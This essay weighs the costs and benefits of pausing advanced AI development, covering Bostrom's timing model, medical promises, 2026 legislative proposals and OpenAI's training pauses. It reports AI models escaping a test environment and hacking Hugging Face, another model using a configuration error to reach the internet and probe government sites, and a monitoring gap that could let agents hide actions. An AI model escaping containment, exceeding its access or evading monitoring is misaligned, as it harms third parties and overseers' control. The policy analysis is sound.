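Bostrom next considers delaying the launch, rather than launching now or never. He supposes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting then makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens.

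Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it to 18%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Bostrom assumes everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives people an average of 40 more years. Those who die during the year of waiting lose an 80% chance of a much longer life, so the loss is 80% of 2.5%, which is also 2 points. Because the gain and loss are nearly equal, the best wait is only about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting gains 5 points and loses about 1.25, so a longer wait makes sense.

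The general formula for the best wait in years is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the starting risk, and *r* measures how fast it falls (0.105 for a fall of a tenth each year). The yearly chance of dying is *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

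| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace. If it hardly falls, waiting achieves little, and if it falls very fast, a short wait removes most of it. When the risk falls by a tenth each year, a government that followed this rule would launch the system once the chance of it killing everyone had dropped to 18.6%, however high it started.

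### Bostrom's case for a brief, late pause

Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest once researchers have the dangerous system, because they can test it directly and use it to help with the work. In a more detailed model, he assumes that the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. The risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by only 5% a year before the system exists, or about 6% over the same length of time.

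In that scenario the system is five years away. The best pause after it arrives is about nine months if the risk is 20% today, and 1.3 years if the risk is 50%. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it.

This supports pausing after the system is built rather than now. If developers in the five-year scenario could choose their own speed, the best plan at 20% risk would be to rush to build the system and then spend 1.3 years making it safer, which would bring the launch forward by 3.7 years.

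Tests of the finished system can justify a longer pause. When Bostrom adds periodic tests and assumes that nobody knows the starting risk, the average wait in the same scenario rises from 1.3 to 3.2 years, and the average risk at launch falls from about 20% to 17%. He warns that tests are useful only if the people in charge will act on the results.

Nobody has measured these rates of progress. Researchers plausibly learn fastest from the real system, but they would have to keep it contained while studying it. If they couldn't, pausing at that stage would be too late.

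### Could a ten-year delay cost a billion lives?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that if a pause delayed major medical discoveries by a decade, it could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people alive today.

Barnett's figure of a billion deaths is more than the roughly 620 million people who die in ten years at 170,000 deaths a day. Reaching a billion would require 274,000 a day. The estimate would fit better if the delayed discoveries were due around the middle of the century, when more people will be old and more will die each year.

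Even 620 million is an upper limit, because it includes deaths from murder, war, car crashes and diseases that doctors can already prevent cheaply. AI would save that many lives only if it prevented every one of the deaths counted, in every country, from the first day.

A more realistic estimate multiplies the ceiling by three fractions: the share of deaths that AI could prevent, the share of those gains that depend on the paused systems, and the share of the pause that delays treatments. If each is one half, a ten-year pause would lead to about 78 million additional deaths. If each is one tenth, it would lead to 620,000. These fractions are guesses, but the death toll is enormous unless they are quite small.

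A catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the patients waiting for cures. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so lowering that risk by one percentage point would save 83 million lives on average. A pause that led to 78 million deaths would therefore have to lower the risk by a little under one point to save as many lives as it lost, and one that led to 620 million deaths would have to lower it by about 7.5 points.

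Barnett accepts that delay would be rational for someone who thinks AI is very likely to wipe out humanity. He thinks speeding up is the better choice for people alive today if the risk is fairly low, for example below 15%. But the size of the risk matters less than how much a pause would reduce it. A pause that halved a 10% risk would save 415 million existing lives on average, while one that left a 40% risk unchanged would save none.

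### What AI companies promise and what AI has delivered

The most specific promise comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who expects AI systems that amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" to compress about a century of biological progress into five to ten years. He thought such systems might arrive as early as late 2026, or a few years later, so even on his timetable most of the cures would come in the 2030s. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in September 2025 that maybe "with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that AI may one day help cure all disease.

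In 2026 Amodei conceded that AI companies, including his own, "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* quotes him and reviews the evidence. The clearest success so far is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted shapes for the proteins of the human body. Researchers had spent about 50 years working out half as many by hand. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, but knowing a protein's shape is only an early step toward developing a drug.

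AI also helps doctors find cancer. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, screening with AI support found 29% more breast cancers than ordinary screening and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Some other systems predict whether a new compound will be toxic, and others help surgeons check that they have removed a whole tumor.

New drugs have been slower to arrive. According to Transformer, no drug described by its makers as AI-discovered had reached the market. Moderna used machine learning to develop a cancer vaccine, but human trials began before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the vaccine is poor evidence of what today's general-purpose models can do. Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. In 2025, the drug improved lung function in a trial with 71 patients.

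The companies' forecasts could still be right despite the lack of approved drugs, because a drug that AI designed in 2023 would normally still be in trials. Treatments from embryonic stem cells were still in trials more than twenty years after scientists first isolated the cells. But AI's benefits to patients so far have come mostly from specialized tools, so they are weak support for the claim that medicine needs superintelligence.

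### Trials, biology and access

The physician Emilia Javorsky argues in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026) that a lack of intelligence isn't the main thing holding medicine back. She works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter calling for an AI pause, so she isn't a neutral judge. She also lost her father to cancer, and found that the survival rate for his disease had barely changed in more than a decade.

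On a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, Javorsky said that AI has made more progress in mathematics and physics than in biology because researchers in those fields know the basic rules. Biologists have no comparable rules to give an AI, so it must learn from measurements, many of which haven't been made. AlphaFold worked because scientists had already built a large, tidy database of protein shapes. Cancer has no such database, and it is more than 200 different diseases. Researchers can't watch a tumor's cells evolve inside a patient, because measuring a cell's contents kills it.

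Clinical trials also take time. Amodei predicted that they could take a single year. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues in response that however good a drug is, a company still has to recruit perhaps 1,000 patients at ten hospitals, satisfy regulators and ship fragile drugs. A trial that tests whether patients stay free of cancer for five years has to run for five years. Even a drug that works may not reach everyone who needs it. In IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), Javorsky says that any treatment is flawed if patients risk bankruptcy to get it.

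Some of her evidence is weaker. She says that medical knowledge once took 50 years to double and now takes 73 days by some estimates, while the number of approved treatments has stayed flat. The doubling time probably reflects growth in publications more than in understanding. The claim about treatments is too pessimistic, at least for the United States, where regulators now approve about twice as many new drugs a year as in the 2000s. She also contrasts more than $540 billion of AI spending in 2026 with the National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion budget, but investors who stopped building data centers would not necessarily fund cancer research instead.

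Defenders of fast AI development can reply that better drugs are easier to test. If a drug's effect is twice as large, researchers need about a quarter as many patients to detect it. Amodei also wants regulators to speed up approval for drugs that work unusually well. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, answers that a better drug doesn't shorten the wait for its results. Doctors could sometimes use a blood test instead of waiting to see who survives, but they first need data from long trials showing that the test predicts survival.

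A more important reply is that slow trials do not necessarily reduce the number of lives lost to a pause, because a drug that AI designs five years later also starts its trials five years later. As with the earlier halts, the pause costs fewer lives only if other necessary work would have held up the drug anyway. During a pause, hospitals could collect the patient data that future AI will need, and governments could make trials faster. If that work would take longer than the pause, the pause might delay nothing. Javorsky's argument about missing data therefore supports a pause better than her argument about slow trials does.

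### How much could narrower AI do?

Javorsky does not want medicine to stop using AI. She expects much of the benefit to come from small models that scientists train on carefully chosen data for one task, often at universities or startups. If a pause left those models alone, patients would lose only what more capable general systems would have added.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *F Cancer*, agrees with much of her essay but thinks she underrates the need for better algorithms. If he is right, present methods won't be enough, and a pause that stopped people from developing new ones would harm patients more.

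Bostrom accepts that other medical progress would change his answer. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years, since most people alive today could expect to live to see it. He treats such a breakthrough as more plausible if superintelligence is decades away, but does not estimate how likely it is. When readers objected to this omission in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine had been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He counted that possibility as another reason to pause late, because patients would get more help from AI before the pause began.

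### Future people and consent

Critics object most strongly to Bostrom's decision to leave out future generations. In earlier work, he had argued that future generations should dominate the calculation. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes that argument: if humanity spreads through space, more than 10²³ people could eventually live, so even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would be worth more than billions of lives today.

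The post replies that Bostrom's original argument concerned events, such as an asteroid strike, that would end all intelligent life. Barnett argues that AI systems that replaced humanity might build a valuable civilization of their own. He also thinks that a theory in which billions of living people barely count must be wrong. But people can reject the astronomical numbers and still care about more than how long they themselves live, since most parents would not trade their grandchildren's existence for a few extra centuries of life.

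Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, takes humanity's point of view instead of the individual's. Individual deaths then no longer count against waiting, and the main reason not to wait is the chance that something other than AI destroys civilization first. Binder still finds that humanity might rationally accept an AGI deployment risk of a few percent, and warns that it would be rational for people who care mainly about their own survival to accept more.

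The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström thinks in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom also misjudges what living people want. He guesses, without giving survey evidence, that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk that AI kills everyone in exchange for a 1,000-year life. He also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

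People would not all make the same choice. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, while healthy young people have less to lose by waiting. But a high risk of illness doesn't always make someone favor speed. Emma Pierson, an AI researcher with roughly a one in four chance of getting breast cancer, has written that "I will wait a little longer for a cure" if it lets people approach AI more carefully.

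Bostrom himself says he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct overall. He sees it as one part of a more complicated answer.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table starts with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, then changes one assumption at a time. The last three rows apply Bostrom's formula to figures he did not use.

| Change to the starting case | Best wait |
|---|---|
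| No change | 8 months |
| The risk starts at 5% | None |
| The risk starts at 50% | 9.4 years |
| Waiting does not reduce the risk | None |
| People value each later year 3% less than the one before | 2.6 years |
| Success raises average remaining life to 60 years, not 1,400 | 10.8 years |
| People die at today's actual rate | About 11 years |
| Only humanity's survival counts, and other dangers threaten it by 0.1% a year | 29 years |

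Bostrom assumes that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. This gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but too many early deaths. At that rate, about 1.8 billion of the people alive today would die within ten years, roughly three times as many as the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day implies. Most people are young enough to survive a ten-year wait and still benefit afterwards.

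The actual death rate is about 0.75% a year. At that rate, the loss from the first year of waiting is 0.6 percentage points instead of 2, while the risk still falls by 2 points. The best wait increases from eight months to about 11 years, or about ten years if the death rate rises as people now alive grow older.

The length of Bostrom's best late pause depends less on the death rate. In the five-year scenario with a 20% risk, he let the death rate fall almost to zero as soon as the system exists. The best pause rose only from about nine months to 1.3 years, because he assumes safety research slows sharply after that point. If researchers could keep up their early pace for longer, the best late pause would be longer.

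## How long could an AI pause hold, and would exempting medical AI help?

A pause by a single AI company will probably last only weeks, because its rivals keep working and it can resume whenever it likes. A national law could hold for a few years, and an international agreement that countries can verify might last longer, but both would be much harder to achieve. Exempting medical AI would probably help a pause last if officials defined the exemption by what a system can do. Defining it by purpose would be much riskier, since the same general model can help with medicine, programming and hacking.

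### The pauses and proposals so far

In March 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In their letter, which Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes in the text of a 2026 bill, they called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that would "include all key actors". If companies did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No leading company stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium.

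The scientists who signed the 1974 Berg letter gave up experiments that they or their colleagues planned to do. Most of the people who signed the 2023 letter calling for an AI pause had no control over the training they wanted to stop. Elon Musk, an exception, started his own AI company that year.

Some company leaders have since said they would slow down if others did. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cites two of them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" on similar terms.

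OpenAI is the company that has paused some of its training. In July 2026, its models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). For two weeks, OpenAI then stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 18, attributes the pause to the hacking and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking skills. OpenAI restarted the training after isolating more of it from the internet and extending its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold, while smaller runs continued.

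Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on September 3. That was 16 days after the company announced the pause, so the pause cannot have kept customers waiting long.

Later that month, another OpenAI model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The resulting pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its training environment. It fixed the flaws they found, cut off internet access and restarted training, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier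 AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Outsiders had little say in that decision. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had still not verified this three weeks after training resumed.

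OpenAI defended both restarts by citing better security rather than promising cures. In this respect, its pauses resemble the recombinant DNA moratorium, which scientists ended once they had agreed on containment. During the September pause, the company also proposed an alternative to repeated halts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document why a major reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it.

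### The 2026 bills and the medical objection

Two American bills would go much further. Senator Sanders's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. In September he and Representative Greg Casar proposed permanently banning superintelligence and pausing work on other advanced AI.

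Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, writes that this pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, list penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and "the corporate death penalty" for companies.

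Opponents immediately raised the medical argument. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, said that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, and that the benefits were already tangible while many of the worst risks were speculative. A few weeks earlier, Londoño (2026) had given a specific example in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Scientists at Stanford had used AI to design viruses that kill drug-resistant bacteria, and Londoño argued that a pause would end such breakthroughs.

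The example is real, but it is a weak argument against the September bill. The Stanford team used Evo, a family of models trained on DNA. The largest Evo 2 model took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a fifth of the bill's threshold, so the pause would not cover it. Another part of the bill might cover Evo. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems with certain warning signs, including the ability to help design biological weapons. A model that designs useful viruses could plausibly help someone design harmful ones.

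Casar replied that the bill would not pause all AI, and said he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". The bill's supporters and opponents both accept that AI could lead to cures, just as both sides in the fight over stem cells accepted that stem cell research could. They disagree about whether medicine needs the systems the bill would stop.

### How AI compares with the earlier cases

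Most people who want an AI pause object to the technology's dangers, and the halts that scientists and officials imposed for safety usually ended once there were rules to replace them. An AI pause would therefore be more likely to be short. But experts on recombinant DNA could spend years studying one laboratory strain of *E. coli*, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months, and evidence that one model is safe may be of little use in judging the next. OpenAI concedes that rigorous safety arguments are difficult because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

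Some objections are also closer to the moral ones. A later statement, quoted by Sanders's office and backed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is both a scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The second condition depends on public agreement, which no experiment can establish.

The power to block legislation would make a national pause hard to enact, but also hard to repeal. President Trump has said that the United States will not be "putting on brakes", and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave the bill little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority, which supporters of fetal-tissue and stem-cell research never had. Unless Trump changes his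 mind, such a law probably can't pass before 2029. If it did pass, its opponents would face the same obstacles in repealing it.

Scientists who disliked the federal limits on stem-cell research could turn to private donors. AI companies don't need government money, so a funding pause would hardly affect them. Their main way around a national law would be to move abroad. The race with China also gives officials a reason unrelated to patients to resist a pause. They may fear that a rival country would gain a decisive military advantage, which no president feared from fetal-tissue transplants. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

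Far more money is at stake too. The gain-of-function pause affected a small number of grants and contracts, while companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. Customers who use AI products every day could keep them during a pause on training new models, which should make it easier to tolerate than a shutdown, but investors have paid for better models.

Medical pressure against an AI pause would take longer to build than it did in the MERS case. The MERS researchers could point to people who were already dying of the disease they studied. Most patients whom an AI pause might harm would not know it, because nobody can say which future drug they are missing. That would change if an AI-designed drug succeeded and its makers said the next one needed a banned system. Because AI could help with many diseases, patients' groups that usually campaign separately might campaign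 together.

The feared harm is larger than in any of the earlier cases, but experts disagree about how likely it is. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has a reason to resist almost any medical argument against a pause, while someone who thinks that danger is imaginary will see only the lost treatments. A serious AI accident could strengthen support for a pause, as Covid-19 did for limits on gain-of-function research. The Hugging Face incident led one company to pause briefly.

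Finally, many of the people who develop AI might cooperate with a pause. Cappelletti reports that several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. Such cooperation should make a legal pause easier to enforce, since employees can report violations.

### How long each kind of pause might last

The estimates in this table are inferences from the earlier cases and from OpenAI's two pauses. They apply only if the pause has already begun, and don't account for how likely that is.

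| Kind of pause | Likely length | What would lengthen it | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company, voluntarily | 1 week to 3 months | Another serious incident, or outside evaluators who must approve the restart | A rival's new model |
| All the leading companies, voluntarily | 3 to 9 months | A way to check on one another | One company leaving |
| National law that ends when an agency has written rules | 1 to 4 years | Slow hiring, lawsuits or an AI disaster | A president who wants weak rules quickly, or a Chinese lead |
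| Verified international agreement | An even chance of collapse within 3 to 7 years | Reliable inspections and a medical exemption | Secret training, or cheaper ways to train |

OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days. A longer one is possible if the company finds a problem it can't fix quickly, but it would lose money and customers with each extra week. A joint pause could last longer because nobody would fall behind. The closest precedents are the two voluntary halts by biologists, which lasted seven months and a year. AI companies have much more to lose than those scientists did, so the estimate for a joint pause is a little shorter.

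The length of a pause set by national law would depend mainly on how long officials took to meet its end condition. The government took 13 months to write the regulations that replaced the 1974 halt on fetal research, and more than three years to replace the gain-of-function pause. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau issued its main mortgage rules two and a half years later. A department for AI would have to write similar rules for a field that changes faster.

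An end condition of this kind could end the pause too early or keep it in place too long. A president who opposed the pause could appoint people who would write lenient rules within months. A president who favored it, or a Senate that refused to confirm anyone, could leave the department short of staff and the pause in force, much as the lack of an ethics board blocked federal funding for in vitro fertilization research. A fixed date on which the pause lapses unless Congress renews it would prevent this, but opponents could then end the pause by blocking renewal.

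A law could also weaken without any change to its wording. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, after three years a company could stay just under a limit of 10²⁵ operations and build a model that would have needed about 23 times as much computing at the start. These efficiency gains would probably slow during a pause, because researchers could not test their ideas on the largest models. Even so, officials might have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would restrict more medical models.

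The estimate for an international agreement assumes a constant yearly chance of collapse. If that chance is 10%, the agreement has a 50% chance of collapsing within about six and a half years. If it is 20%, that takes about three years. Nobody knows the real rate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally halted nuclear tests in late 1958, with no inspections. The halt lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

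In 1963 the same countries signed a nuclear test ban treaty that has lasted more than sixty years. But it exempted underground tests, partly because the countries could not agree on inspections, and they went on to conduct hundreds of them. So a broad exemption can help an agreement survive while much of the activity continues.

### What the proposals allow for medical AI

None of the main proposals would stop all medical AI, but few deal with it directly. PauseAI, a campaign group, proposes to halt general systems more powerful than GPT-4 and says this would not affect narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, published a draft international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and research that could lead to superintelligence. The agreement would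 keep existing safe applications available.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What this means for medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Small specialized models could continue |
| March 2026 bill | Construction of new AI data centers | Researchers could use existing data centers, but would compete for space |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | Smaller models could continue, unless they show the warning signs |
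| PauseAI's proposal | General systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Narrow systems are explicitly left out |
| Draft international agreement | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | Most specialized models could continue, but the largest might need permission |

Sanders and Casar list no medical exemption in their summary, but their computing threshold would act as one. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took thousands of times less computing than the threshold, so the pause would not cover it. The draft international agreement sets a lower limit, closer to what biologists already use. In 2024 EvolutionaryScale announced that it had trained ESM3, a model for designing proteins, with slightly more than 10²⁴ operations. A similar model would exceed the international limit but fall outside the Sanders–Casar pause.

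Computing thresholds are useful because officials can measure computing power without judging anyone's motives. But they are a poor guide to danger in biology, where a small model trained on the right data might help someone make a pathogen. They also don't help a scientist who needs a large general system.

An exemption based on medical purpose would help that scientist, but every leading AI company could claim it. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both promised that their general systems will help cure disease. If such a promise were enough to qualify, a company could train the system the pause was meant to stop and call it a medical project.

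### How Scientist AI might help

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues suggest a third way to draw the line, based on how a system behaves. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they argue that the greatest danger comes from agentic AI, which pursues goals by taking actions over many steps. They propose instead building Scientist AI, which would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, that year to develop the idea.

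Scientist AI would have two main parts. A world model would produce competing theories to explain the available data and estimate how likely each one is. A second program would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and colleagues also want the system to treat what people write as evidence to explain. If someone writes that a drug works, the system should consider that this might be true, but also that the writer might be mistaken or selling the drug.

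Suppose scientists think a new antibiotic is equally likely to work by blocking a certain enzyme or by damaging the bacterium's outer membrane. Testing it on ordinary bacteria again wouldn't show which theory is right, because both predict that the bacteria will die. The scientists would learn more from a strain with an altered enzyme, which has a 90% chance of surviving the drug if the enzyme theory is right and a 10% chance if the membrane theory is right. If the strain survives, the probability of the enzyme theory rises from 50% to 90%. Scientist AI could compare thousands of possible experiments in this way and recommend the most informative one. People would then decide whether to carry it out.

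A pause that allowed such non-agentic systems would preserve much of the medical benefit people hope to get from AI, especially where researchers mainly lack good hypotheses. It would preserve less if AI's main benefit turned out to be the labor of thousands of agents running experiments and analyzing results around the clock. Nobody appears to have shown that a non-agentic system can match the best agents at research.

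Scientist AI would also be easy to misuse. A programmer could write software that repeatedly asks it which action would best achieve some goal and automatically carries out the answer. The combined system would be an agent, even though Scientist AI itself is not. Regulators would therefore have to examine the whole system, including the software and equipment around the model.

### Lessons from earlier exceptions

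The public-health exception to the gain-of-function pause suggests that a medical exemption could relieve pressure on a pause without destroying it. Officials could exempt the MERS mouse studies and keep the most alarming bird-flu work on hold because the two involved different experiments. A medical exemption to an AI pause would work the same way if the useful medical systems were mostly different from the dangerous ones, but the model that is best at drug research might also be the best at breaking into computers.

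Officials can also narrow a restriction by how they interpret its terms, as the NIH did when it ruled that the gain-of-function pause did not cover EcoHealth's coronavirus project. Officials in charge of an AI pause would face similar disputes about what counts as "narrow", "medical" or "agentic". The Sanders–Casar bill already has this problem with "superintelligence", which its sponsors define as AI that can match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some existing models arguably do that, so companies would have a strong reason to press for a narrower interpretation.

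The 1999 legal opinion on stem cells separated the destruction of an embryo from later research on its cells. An AI company could similarly train a large model in a country with no pause, let an American hospital use it, and argue that the hospital had trained nothing. President Bush addressed the equivalent problem in 2001 by funding research only on existing cell lines. An AI pause could likewise let medical researchers use any model trained before it began. They would gain a powerful tool without giving anyone a reason to train a more dangerous one. Many of Bush's cell lines proved unusable, but models don't wear out. Researchers could also test in advance whether the existing models were good enough.

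Exemptions can also weaken the argument for a rule. If officials allow a large system to work on cancer, people will reasonably ask why a similar one can't work on clean energy or cyberdefense. Londoño already argues that a pause would help hackers by depriving defenders of the best models. OpenAI chose which work to prioritize during its own restrictions in August, when it moved safety and alignment research to its new secure environment first. A government would have to make many such choices, in public and under pressure from lobbyists.

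On balance an exemption still seems worth having. Without one, every patients' group with a plausible case would have to oppose the whole pause.

### A drug-discovery system that runs its own experiments

Imagine that a national pause covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and that a company asks for permission to search for a new antibiotic. Its system has three parts:

- A chemistry model, trained with 10²² operations, predicts which molecules will kill bacteria.
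- A general language model, trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, reads the literature, chooses molecules and plans experiments.
- A robotic laboratory makes and tests the molecules, then sends the results back to the language model, which plans the next round.

The chemistry model is a thousand times below the threshold, so it needs no permission. The language model is above it, so the regulator would first have to decide whether the rule applies to using such a model or only to training one. If the company trained the language model before the pause, allowing its use would not encourage anyone to train another.

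The company might also want to improve the language model with medical data. A hundred updates of 10²³ operations each would equal the threshold, so the regulator would need to count their operations together and test whether the updates had made the model better at anything besides medicine.

It would then have to decide how much control people must keep. The company might offer to have a scientist approve every experiment. But if the robots run 2,000 experiments a week, one scientist working 40 hours would have 72 seconds for each, too little for a careful review. Having scientists approve whole batches and limiting the robots to an agreed list of materials would make more sense.

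Such a list would be important because drug discovery can itself be dangerous. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had changed a drug-design program to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The program was small and specialized, so a rule aimed only at large general models would have missed it. The regulator would have to ask whether a company's chemistry model could do the same, even if the model fell below the threshold.

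As under the 2017 pathogen framework, the regulator should ask whether a safer method would do. Here the company could use Scientist AI, or the chemistry model alone, and let people plan the experiments. Suppose the search takes 60 rounds, and each round takes one day with the full system and three days with human planners. The safer method would then delay the drug by 120 days, or about four months. That delay could lead to deaths if the infection is common, but it is short compared with the years of trials that follow. If people could not find the drug without the full system, the company would have a much better case for using it.

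The company would probably promise to stop if the system behaved unexpectedly. A similar promise from EcoHealth gave little protection, so the regulator might require independent monitoring instead. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. That is probably fast enough to stop most chemistry experiments, but not an agent that has reached the internet, so the laboratory should be offline.

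A sensible regulator would probably let the company use the older language model for a year, offline, with people approving each batch of experiments, and would publish its reasons. It would refuse a request to train a larger general model for the same project unless the company could show that the older one had failed. A larger general model might find better antibiotics, as the company could argue, but the company could also train a larger chemistry model, which would be much easier to restrict to medical use.
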